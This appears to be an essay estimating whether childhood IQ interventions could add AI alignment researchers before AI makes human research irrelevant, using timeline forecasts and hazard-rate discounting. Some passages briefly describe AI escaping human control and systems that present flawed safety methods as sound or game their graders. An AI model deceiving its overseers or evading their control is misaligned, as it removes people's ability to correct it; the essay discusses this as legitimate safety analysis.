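This is the best case for childhood interventions, and also shows how much fade-out reduces the benefit. If every child kept a gain of 6 IQ points, roughly what PROBIT found at age six, over three times as many people would have IQs above 145. If the gain shrank to the 0.8 points PROBIT found at age 16, only about a fifth more would.

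The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the bell curve holds far from the average, where data are sparse, and that everyone gains the same amount, including children who would have scored 145 anyway. If lead had taken 6 points from every American born in the late 1960s, it would have reduced the number of people above 145 in that generation by about 70%. That would be a surprisingly large loss, so perhaps the average loss was smaller or the ablest children lost less than the rest.

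No trial can check the assumption directly. Even among PROBIT's 13,427 teenagers, the bell curve predicts only about 18 scores above 145 across both groups. If a programme nearly doubled the number in one group, researchers would still struggle to distinguish the increase from chance.

IQ is also only part of research ability. If a gain of 0.2 standard deviations in IQ raised research ability by only 0.1 standard deviations, the number of people at least 3 standard deviations above average in research ability would rise by a factor of 1.38 instead of 1.89.

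The assumption that fits wealthy countries worst is that everyone gains. Leaded petrol affected nearly every child, so removing it could have helped future researchers as much as anyone, but the problems that remain affect a minority. If only a tenth of children gain 3 IQ points, and those children otherwise resemble the rest, the number of people with an IQ above 145 rises by about 9%.

The tenth of children who gain probably don't resemble the rest. In Baby's First Years, children in both groups scored about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations below the norm for vocabulary, and a third to a half below it for executive function. On an IQ scale, that would put them between 92 and 97. In PROBIT, teenagers whose mother or father hadn't finished secondary school scored 5 to 6 points below those whose parent had a degree. Few children in a group with a lower average are close enough to 145 for a 3-point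 gain to take them past it. If the tenth who gain start from an average of 95, the total number of children above 145 rises by 3.5%, and if they start from 90, it rises by 1.1%.

So gains among deprived children add people at the top of the ability range, but very few. The bell curve may slightly underestimate this number, because a deprived group can include some very able children whom lead or poor nutrition has held back a long way. A programme that found those children would have a larger effect than the average gain suggests.

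### From high scorers to alignment researchers

Most people with very high IQ scores will never work on alignment. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, of whom about 4,900 would score above 145 as adults. At that rate, roughly 100,000 people aged 25 to 45 would score that high. If one in 1,000 of them worked on alignment, the country would have about 100 such researchers, and if one in 100 did, it would have about 1,000. Both shares are guesses, and the second is probably too high.

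The next table applies them to a single year of American births. Where only a tenth of children gain, everyone else averages 100.

| Who gains | Extra people above 145 | Extra researchers at 1 in 1,000 | Extra researchers at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 3 points | 4,340 | 4.3 | 43 |
| Everyone, by 1 point | 1,180 | 1.2 | 12 |
| A tenth averaging 100, by 3 points | 430 | 0.4 | 4 |
| A tenth averaging 95, by 3 points | 160 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
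| A tenth averaging 90, by 3 points | 50 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A lasting gain of 3 points for every American child would be worth having because it could add dozens of researchers per year of births, but no trial in a wealthy country has come close to showing such a gain. The last two rows are more realistic, though even they assume a larger effect than Baby's First Years found. They imply between 0.05 and 1.5 extra researchers per year of births, compared with about 120 fellows in a single MATS cohort.

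Alignment research also needs people below 145. With a threshold of 130, the programme in the last row would add about 1,080 people instead of 50, but a much smaller share of them would go into alignment. The percentage increase is a better guide to how much the field would grow, and it is similar at both thresholds, at 1.4% above 130 and 1.1% above 145. If able people were equally likely to become alignment researchers whatever their background, the field would grow by about 1%.

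Removing lead in poorer countries looks more promising because it could help many more children. Suppose a third of the roughly 130 million children born each year gained 3 IQ points, from an average of 90. About 6,000 more of them would score above 145, which would mean six more alignment researchers per year of births if one in 1,000 entered the field. At present their chances are surely worse, because many would lack good schools or the money to study abroad, and for them IQ might not be the main obstacle.

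### Whether the extra ability would speed up AI instead

Some of the more capable people would build AI instead of working on alignment, which could bring forward the cut-off date. Benson-Tilsen takes this objection seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, but that paper is about human intelligence amplification in general, and mostly about gains much larger than a few points.

One reply to the claim that making people smarter would increase the risk from AI uses the reversal test, which Bostrom helped develop for arguments about human enhancement. The test is to consider whether making people less smart would reduce the risk. Benson-Tilsen expects most people to say no. Anyone who says no but still opposes making people smarter has to believe that the present level of intelligence happens to be the best one, which would be a coincidence. Benson-Tilsen concludes that more intelligence would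 probably reduce the risk, but admits that this isn't a proof.

The test is less persuasive when applied to lead. Almost everyone would refuse to put lead back into petrol to slow down AI, but mainly because it would poison children, so we can infer little from their refusal about how they think it would affect AI risk. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could consistently say that a less able population would build it later and that poisoning children would still be wrong.

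Benson-Tilsen's other main reply is that alignment needs more ability than building AGI does. Developers can see whether a system's performance is improving, and can try again when it isn't. It is much harder to tell whether a system will keep pursuing the intended goal as it becomes more capable, and if a failure kills everyone, nobody can learn from it. Researchers therefore have to rely more on thinking and less on trial and error. Benson-Tilsen also reports having worked on the problem for years, alongside people of even greater ability, without getting very far. That is consistent with the claim, but it could also be because no human can solve the problem, or because the group chose the wrong approach.

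In an online discussion of these arguments, one commenter agreed that alignment probably has the higher threshold for an individual, but thought this was only weak evidence about which problem is harder for society. Newton, Maxwell and Shannon probably needed more raw intelligence than the people who helped invent decent steam engines or rockets, but the engines and rockets may still have been harder to achieve because they took far more hours of work, more frustration and more personal risk. Benson-Tilsen accepted the distinction and guessed that alignment is hard in both ways. If alignment needs a lot of ordinary skilled work, the case for childhood programmes is somewhat stronger, because they mostly add people who are able but not extraordinary.

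Another commenter saw the problem as a failure to coordinate, and suspected that smarter people would just race to AGI faster. Benson-Tilsen had also argued that abler leaders of AI companies would understand the danger better. The commenter replied that those leaders are already very intelligent, and claimed to be less intelligent than they are but to reason better about the risk. Benson-Tilsen conceded that his argument about leaders was not a strong one for amplification. It is weaker still for childhood interventions, because an extra 3 points is unlikely to change how a chief executive judges the risk.

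Suppose Benson-Tilsen is right that useful work on AGI requires an IQ of 145 and useful work on alignment requires 160. A 3-point gain for everyone would multiply the number of people above 145 by 1.89 and the number above 160 by 2.28, so the ratio of potential alignment researchers to potential AGI developers would rise by about a fifth. But if the gain went only to a tenth of children, whose IQs averaged 90 beforehand, the number above 145 would rise by 1.1% and the number above 160 by 0.9%. A programme for deprived children would then help AI development very slightly more than alignment, although the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these figures.

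People's choice of field probably matters more than either threshold. AI companies employ far more people to build AI than to align it, so most of the extra talent would presumably go into building it too, unless pay or public attitudes changed. But one more good researcher may make a bigger difference in alignment because the field is smaller. The delay limits the harm as well as the benefit, because children who grow up too late to help with alignment will also be too late to make AGI arrive sooner.

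## When AI could make further human research irrelevant

With a lag of 30 years, an early-life programme that starts in 2027 produces its first researcher in 2057. That researcher can help with alignment only if the cut-off date has not yet come. The cut-off date is when the first of at least three possible events happens: AI replaces human researchers, AI escapes human control, or someone solves alignment.

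### How each event would end the work

If people can no longer correct AI systems or switch them off, later discoveries about alignment will come too late to apply. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

Alignment research could end well, with the problem solved and little left for an additional researcher to do. This would require a method that reliably made any AI system pursue what people intend, including systems designed by other AI systems. A method that worked on one generation of AI but failed on the next would not be enough.

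AI could replace human alignment researchers without causing a disaster or solving alignment. Suppose that in 2045 AI systems do alignment research better than any person, follow instructions and run in millions of copies, while alignment remains unsolved and people remain in charge. A gifted 20-year-old who joined the field would make no difference to alignment, because the AI systems would already have tested most of her ideas and could test the rest within hours.

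AI could make further human research irrelevant within a few years of matching human research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that AI research effort would then be growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human researchers. If the two started out equal, the human share of the total would fall to 4% the next year and below 0.2% the year after. The estimate extrapolates trends in computing power and efficiency that could easily slow down, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. If AI effort only tripled each year, the human share would still drop below 1% within five years.

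Premise 3, that research ability is worth nothing after the cut-off date, is therefore slightly too strong if AI replaces human researchers, because the value of their work would shrink over several years. This hardly matters when the lag between improving a child's environment and producing a researcher is 20 years or more.

People can also accept premise 2 without expecting a catastrophe. Irving's estimate leaves about a 50% chance that humanity survives, and in most futures where it does, smarter-than-human AI would presumably be doing the research.

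### Whether people would still be needed

AI systems might be able to do alignment research without being trustworthy. A system with aims of its own could present a flawed safety method as sound, and a system that had learned to please its graders might do the same without planning to. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no program can confirm that an argument for a new AI system's safety is correct. Someone trustworthy has to judge the argument, which for now means a person.

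This is a good reason to expect human researchers to matter for some time after AI can do most of their work. But today's children could contribute only if that period is very long. If AI could do the research by 2035, a researcher who started in 2057 could help check it only if it had stayed untrustworthy but under control for 22 years. The AI systems would probably keep improving, and an extra 3 IQ points would do little to help a person keep up with them. Governments could prolong the period by restricting what AI may do, but that would be a form of deliberate slowdown.

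Another reply is that alignment is partly about what people value, which AI can't settle without consulting them. This is true and could keep people involved indefinitely. But most of them would only be asked what they want, and answering takes no special ability. A wiser population might do better on harder questions, such as how to weigh one group's wishes against another's. Better childhoods could help a little with those questions, even late in the century.

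MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems can't be left to later AI systems, either because the problems will arrive before any aligned superintelligence or because the solutions have to be in place beforehand. An agreement to share power, for instance, is easier to reach before anyone knows who will have the most powerful AI. This supports using the judgement of people who are already adults.

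### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most influential recent evidence on timing comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

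The measure behind this, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) did not explain the change. It guessed that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Other causes probably mattered more at first. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. So part of the speed-up seems to have come from a better kind of model, before AI was doing much of the research.

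The estimate also varies with the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress may have accelerated only on tasks that a computer can grade, not on messier ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

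A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

- Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Growth in compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving by more than the overall figure suggests. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the credit, Cotra puts this at 2 to 3 times the old rate.
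- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers must therefore be working 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as fast.
- Researchers use up the easier ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. That brings the speed-up today to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close, though people tend to misjudge their own productivity. If AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

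METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. It also found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers had seen early signs of such contributions. So people were still doing work that mattered at Anthropic in October 2026, and the forecasts differ on how long that will last.

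### Current forecasts

The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapidly accelerating AI development. Its members count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather rely only on them than on the best human team working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's members expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

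METR's estimate influenced them more than any other evidence. If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% speed-up, then AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, but notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

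Lifland and colleagues made several simple extrapolations in addition to their full model. One extends the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, and predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another extends the trend in how much employees say AI speeds up their work, and predicts one in mid-2028. The methods give fairly similar dates, but most of them use data from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

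Human alignment research could still matter after a superhuman AI researcher is built. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, so human researchers would still have plenty of work to do. They might have very little time to do it, because the same system could be building its successors.

Larger panels expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that does two things:

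- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

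Small changes in the question can move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, describes a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that alone can hardly explain a 69-year gap, so the respondents' forecasts were probably inconsistent. The review places the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power in the 2030s.

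### How past forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, but most of the same groups' short-term predictions have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, AI researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by around 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that it could do so by 2024 at the latest, and arguably in 2023.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by various groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts as a LEAP panellist also underestimated progress. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

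The panel's forecasts started to go out of date while the survey was still open. One question asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were all 3 to 4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

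The largest forecasting error was probably in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that in September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

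This record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to abandon them. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. AGI as LEAP defines it is more like those outcomes than like a mathematics benchmark, because it requires good performance in every office occupation at a reasonable price. Todd also found that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, so even one of the best recent forecasts was a little too fast.

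### The case for a longer wait

Benson-Tilsen doubts that present AI systems are close to AGI, arguing that they mostly copy skills people have already recorded in text and code. On this view, people do not yet know how to build a system that keeps working out new ways to think, as humanity has done. Building one would take several more deep ideas about intelligence, and since each builds on the last, hiring more researchers would barely speed up the work.

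Benson-Tilsen argues that the lack of an obvious obstacle to AGI doesn't mean developers can build it, just as a bridge doesn't stay up merely because nobody can see why it would fall. Animal breeders can succeed without understanding genetics because evolution has already filled the animals' genomes with useful variation. AI developers have no comparable store of parts for a general mind, so they have to understand how to make one.

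The mathematical results of 2026 count against the strong version of this argument. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. Copying can explain why a model writes fluent essays, but nobody had written down solutions to these problems for it to copy. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, and had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

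They also make some older criticism out of date. A cognitive scientist who argued against short timelines in 2025 could still write that there was no known case of a language model significantly accelerating any part of science. The critic also cited a new mathematics test on which the best model scored 25% and the others below 5%. Another of the critic's complaints has held up better, which is that psychologists check that a human intelligence test predicts performance outside the test, but far fewer people have done the same for AI benchmarks.

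A weaker version of Benson-Tilsen's argument survives. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. The model was combining ideas that people had already developed. Inventing a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, may be a different kind of achievement. If AGI or alignment requires that kind, solved problems are weaker evidence than they seem that either is near.

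Mathematics is also unusually easy to train on, because a model can attempt a problem thousands of times while a computer checks each answer and reinforces whatever worked. Most work can't be checked this way. One Oxford philosopher who studies AI risk suggests that an AI learning to run a café by the same method might have to bankrupt 100,000 cafés first. Growth in computing power could also slow, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending. The philosopher's median estimate for the arrival of AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science was 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to over a century away.

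Nobody can automatically check whether an alignment method will keep a more capable system safe, as they can check a mathematical proof. AI might therefore replace alignment researchers later than it replaces mathematicians or programmers. But progress in capabilities is easier to check than progress in alignment, so AI could speed up capabilities research long before it could take over alignment research. The cut-off date might then come through loss of control, while human alignment researchers were still badly needed.

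### The chance that children would be in time

A forecast becomes useful for judging childhood programmes once it is expressed as a survival probability, the chance that the cut-off date has not come by a given year. As an approximation, suppose that the cut-off comes when AGI does. The LEAP experts give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. The survival probability for 2050 is then

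1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

The same calculation gives 80% for 2039 and 40% for 2065. The annual hazard, which is the probability that the cut-off comes in the next year if it has not come already, averages about 2% up to 2050. Multiplying two medians is not strictly correct, because the experts who think AGI most likely may also expect it soonest, but the result should be roughly right.

If we allow for the panel's record by assuming that AGI takes half as long to arrive as the experts expect, the 2074 date in their forecast becomes 2050 and the survival probability falls sharply, to about 35%. The Oxford philosopher's much wider range also gives a survival probability of about a third.

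Lifland and colleagues don't estimate the probability that AI will still not have surpassed top experts by 2050, but their forecast suggests it is not much above zero. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will not surpass top experts before 2028. If AI then had a 10% chance of doing so in each later year, the probability that it would not have done so by 2050 would be 3% to 6%. With a 20% chance each year, that probability would be 0.5% or less. All these figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

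| Forecast | What has to arrive | Chance that it has not arrived by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, without a slowdown | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | About 0.3% to 6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, with waits halved | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all office work | About 35% |
| Large survey of AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | Just under 50% |
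| Forecasting Research Institute, as given | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all office work | About 60% |

None of these milestones is the cut-off date itself. A system that beats nine out of ten professionals might still be worse than the best alignment researchers, so the cut-off could come later than the panel's AGI. It could also come earlier, because the panel's date depends on a commercial product and on a majority of experts agreeing about it, and a company could lose control of an unreleased model well before then.

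The choice of forecast matters more than either of these corrections. Weighting the panel's forecast and Lifland and colleagues' forecast equally gives a survival probability for 2050 of a little over 30%, so Premise 2 would have roughly a one in three chance of being false. Lifland and colleagues' shorter forecast should probably get more weight, because the panel's survey closed before the mathematical results of September and October and before METR published its estimate. Giving the shorter forecast three quarters of the weight would still leave a nearly one in five chance that Premise 2 is false.

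## What a benefit is worth if it may arrive too late

If there is a one in three chance that human alignment research will still matter in 2050, research that starts then has about a third of the expected value it would have if nobody were building AGI. A good project can still be worthwhile after that reduction, since people regularly disagree by more than a factor of three about a project's cost or chance of success. But the loss grows with every year of waiting, at a rate that depends heavily on the forecast.

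### The price of delay

The simplest case is a constant annual hazard, *p*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and each further year multiplies it by the same amount, so the survival probability after *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an adult joins alignment research today and produces something useful in 3 years. A child who would be equally good at the work, conceived once a nutrition programme has started, does useful research at 26, which is 27 years from now. The adult's work arrives in time with probability (1 − *p*)³ and the child's with probability (1 − *p*)²⁷. Dividing the child's probability by the adult's gives (1 − *p*)²⁴, so only the 24-year gap matters. The same ratio applies to every later year of their careers.

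| Annual hazard | Median wait for the cut-off date | Value of a researcher who starts 24 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 0.62 |
| 5% | 14 years | 0.29 |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.08 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.005 |

At a hazard of 5% a year, one adult researcher working now is worth between three and four equally able researchers who start 24 years later. At 20%, one is worth more than 200. Current forecasts range from about 2% a year for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel to more than 20% for the AI Futures Project.

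### Not knowing the hazard

Nobody knows the right hazard rate, but averaging the candidate rates gives badly wrong answers over long periods.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that the hazard is 50% a year, and gives the remaining 10% to a hazard of 2%. The average hazard is about 45%, and at that rate the chance of getting through 25 years is around 3 in 10 million. But the hazard isn't 45% on either view. The correct method is to work out the survival probability on each view and then average those:

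0.9 × 0.5²⁵ + 0.1 × 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.00000003 + 0.06 ≈ 6%.

That is about 200,000 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the minority view. Someone can think AGI is almost certainly imminent and still see a 6% chance that researchers will be needed in 25 years.

The economist Martin Weitzman proved the general version of this for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Economists need an interest rate to calculate what a distant benefit is worth today, but nobody can predict that rate. Weitzman showed that they should average the present value of a future dollar at each possible rate (the discount factor) instead of averaging the rates. Over time, a dollar discounted at a high rate becomes worth almost nothing compared with one discounted at a low rate, so in the very long run only the lowest rate matters. Weitzman was thinking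 of climate change, and the same arithmetic applies when a hazard rate replaces the interest rate.

The overall hazard therefore falls over time, even though it is constant on each view. In the example, it starts at 45% and falls to 13% after five years without a cut-off and 2.5% after ten, because ten such years would almost rule out the view that the chance of a cut-off is 50% every year.

Spreading the uncertainty more smoothly also helps slow projects. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, which covers how people and animals value delayed rewards, describes an animal that stores food without knowing how likely a rival is to steal it. If the animal weights each possible hazard by its probability, the value of the stored food can decline as

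1 / (1 + *kn*),

where *n* is the delay in years. This holds exactly when the probability of each hazard rate falls off exponentially as the rate rises, with an average of *k*. For an average of 20% a year, a 24-year delay leaves 17% of the value, compared with about half a percent if the hazard were definitely 20%. That is a generous assumption for anyone defending a slow project, because it puts almost a 10% chance on hazards below 2%.

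These results depend heavily on how much probability one gives the slow view. If the person in the example gave it 1% instead of 10%, the 25-year survival probability would drop from 6% to 0.6%. Lowering the majority's hazard from 50% to 20% would raise it by only about 0.3 percentage points. So what matters for childhood programmes is the chance that AGI takes more than 25 years, and arguments about whether it will come in two years or four are nearly irrelevant.

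### Benson-Tilsen's model

Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, used hazards to estimate what it would be worth to speed up human intelligence amplification. The essay imagines a plan that would prevent AGI from destroying the world and compares starting it *s*₁ years from now with starting it later, at *s*₂. The earlier start makes a difference only if AGI arrives in the gap, after the early version of the plan would have finished but before the late version would have. The reduction in risk is

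∫ *f*(*t*) [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*, for *t* from 0 to infinity.

*f*(*t*) is the probability density for the plan taking *t* years, and *F*(*u*) is the probability that AGI has arrived by year *u*. The term in square brackets is the probability that AGI arrives in the gap if the plan takes *t* years. The integral averages this probability over all possible values of *t*.

If AGI had a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years, starting five years sooner would cut the risk by about five percentage points, provided the plan took well under a century. Benson-Tilsen calls that forecast implausible and uses it only to show how the formula works.

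In the more realistic example, the amplified people cannot solve alignment in the first 20 years after the method exists. They then go through ten stages of research, one after another. Each stage takes two years on average, but its length is random, so the research averages 20 years and could easily take 14 or 26. AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Under these assumptions, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk by about 2.3 percentage points.

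The figure is the difference between two chances of success. With a 5% hazard, the plan has a 10.4% chance of finishing before AGI if it starts in 5 years, and an 8.1% chance if it starts in 10. Benson-Tilsen also reports that moving the start from 15 years away to 5 raises the chance by 4.2 percentage points, from 15 to 10 by 1.8, and from 20 to 10 by 3.2.

All of these depend on the hazard. The next table repeats the calculation for a start in 5 years instead of 10.

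| Annual hazard | Finishes in time if started in 5 years | Finishes in time if started in 10 years | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41% | 37% | 0.039 |
| 5% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 0.023 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.004 |
| 20% | 0.009% | 0.003% | 0.00006 |

The benefit of the speed-up peaks at a hazard of around 2%. If the hazard is much lower, AGI probably comes after both versions of the plan have finished, and the speed-up makes little difference. If it is much higher, AGI probably comes before either has finished. At 20%, the speed-up has about one chance in 16,000 of mattering. But someone who assigned a 75% probability to a 20% hazard and 25% to a 2% hazard would still expect a reduction of about 0.01, for the reason Weitzman gave.

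*FAQ* has a simpler version from August 2026, in which the world is safe in exactly 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is then the probability that AGI arrives in that decade. At a 5% hazard this is

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 0.05,

and at 10% it is still about 0.01. Benson-Tilsen describes a 10% hazard as an extremely aggressive forecast, and argues that even a one-point cut in the risk of extinction is very valuable. That is true, but several serious forecasters now expect AGI sooner than a 10% hazard would suggest. At 20% the same ten-year speed-up is worth about 0.0001.

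### What has to be true for the model to work

Benson-Tilsen assumes that the amplified people will eventually solve alignment, with a 93% chance of doing so within 50 years of the method's creation, which Benson-Tilsen admits is arguably optimistic. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that AGI always ends in disaster without the plan. Both assumptions are easy to correct, because the result scales in proportion to each probability. If amplified people had only a 50% chance of ever solving alignment, and AGI without their help had a 50% chance of going well anyway, the 2.3 points would shrink to about 0.6.

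Other dangers would also reduce the benefit's value. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a longer wait for superintelligence means longer exposure to risks it might have reduced, such as those from synthetic biology. But McAleese also lists cognitive enhancement among the things that could make AI less dangerous.

The assumption that the plan's progress is independent of when AGI arrives is harder to correct for. If AGI comes soon, better AI might speed up both the biology and the alignment research, but that wouldn't help much because children would still take as long to grow up. If AGI takes 40 years, the most likely reasons are that governments held it back or that building it required several deep new ideas. In the second case, alignment researchers might spend much of that time unsure what kind of system they had to align, so the ten stages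 could also take longer.

A long wait also gives everyone else time to work on the problem. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when efforts to make AI go well matter most, argues that governments and philanthropists will have put far more into preventing an AI takeover if AGI comes later. The risk will then probably be lower even without the amplified people, which leaves less for them to remove.

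None of these corrections defeats the case for reprogenetics. But early-life interventions clearly fail the model's assumption that the gain is large enough to solve alignment. In Benson-Tilsen's model, people as they are now never solve it and amplified people do. This makes some sense if "amplified" means an expected IQ of 175, but it makes no sense for a generation 3 points ahead of its parents. If alignment is too hard for today's best researchers, it will almost certainly be too hard for a field with a few more people like them. If it isn't too hard, today's researchers will solve it given enough time, and a childhood programme can at most help them do so a little sooner.

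### The same calculation for a few IQ points

Even a modest speed-up can have value, and a simplified example shows roughly how much. Suppose the alignment field stays the same size and, at its present pace, would solve the problem in 40 years, at the end of 2066. Suppose also that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, who are spread evenly over the ages 25 to 45. A childhood programme begins in 2027, with its first births in 2028, and produces 1% more researchers in each age group it reaches. That is about the increase we would expect if a tenth of children, with an average IQ of 90, gained 3 points.

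The first beneficiaries join the field in 2053, and by 2066 they fill 14 of the 21 age groups. Over those 14 years, the programme adds as much work as making the whole field 1% larger for five years. This brings the solution forward by a twentieth of a year, or 18 days. The reduction in risk is the probability that AGI would have arrived in those 18 days.

The last column of the table shows the best case from the earlier calculations, in which every child who might become a researcher gains 3 IQ points and the number of people above 145 rises by 89%. In this case, the solution comes almost three years sooner.

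| Annual hazard | Reduction in risk from 1% more researchers | Reduction in risk from 89% more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 percentage points | 2.7 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

At a 5% hazard, the realistic programme does about a seventieth as much as Benson-Tilsen's five-year speed-up. The best case does nearly as much as the speed-up, but it needs the full 3-point gain in every country that researchers come from. It also assumes that doubling the number of able people doubles the speed of research. If research consists of stages that must happen in order, as in Benson-Tilsen's model, extra people would help far less.

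Even a 0.03 percentage point reduction in the risk of human extinction is not obviously negligible, because with 8 billion people alive it would prevent more than 2 million deaths on average. But this way of counting makes nearly every contribution to alignment look enormous, so it can't show that childhood programmes are a good way to contribute. In a field of 3,000 people, having 1% more researchers for five years adds 150 person-years of work. Ten extra adults who started now would do the same amount by about 2042. If the problem turned out to need 20 years of work instead of 40, only the adults would have helped.

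### Whether early or late work is worth more

In the price-of-delay formula, a year of research counts as equally useful at any time before the cut-off date. There are reasons to think otherwise, and not all of them favour working early.

*Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argues for projects that take several years to have an effect. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. A new book, for example, takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have much effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might come too soon, but he now meets many people who work on the largest risks because they read it.

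Slow projects can also grow in ways that quick ones cannot. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago one researcher was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

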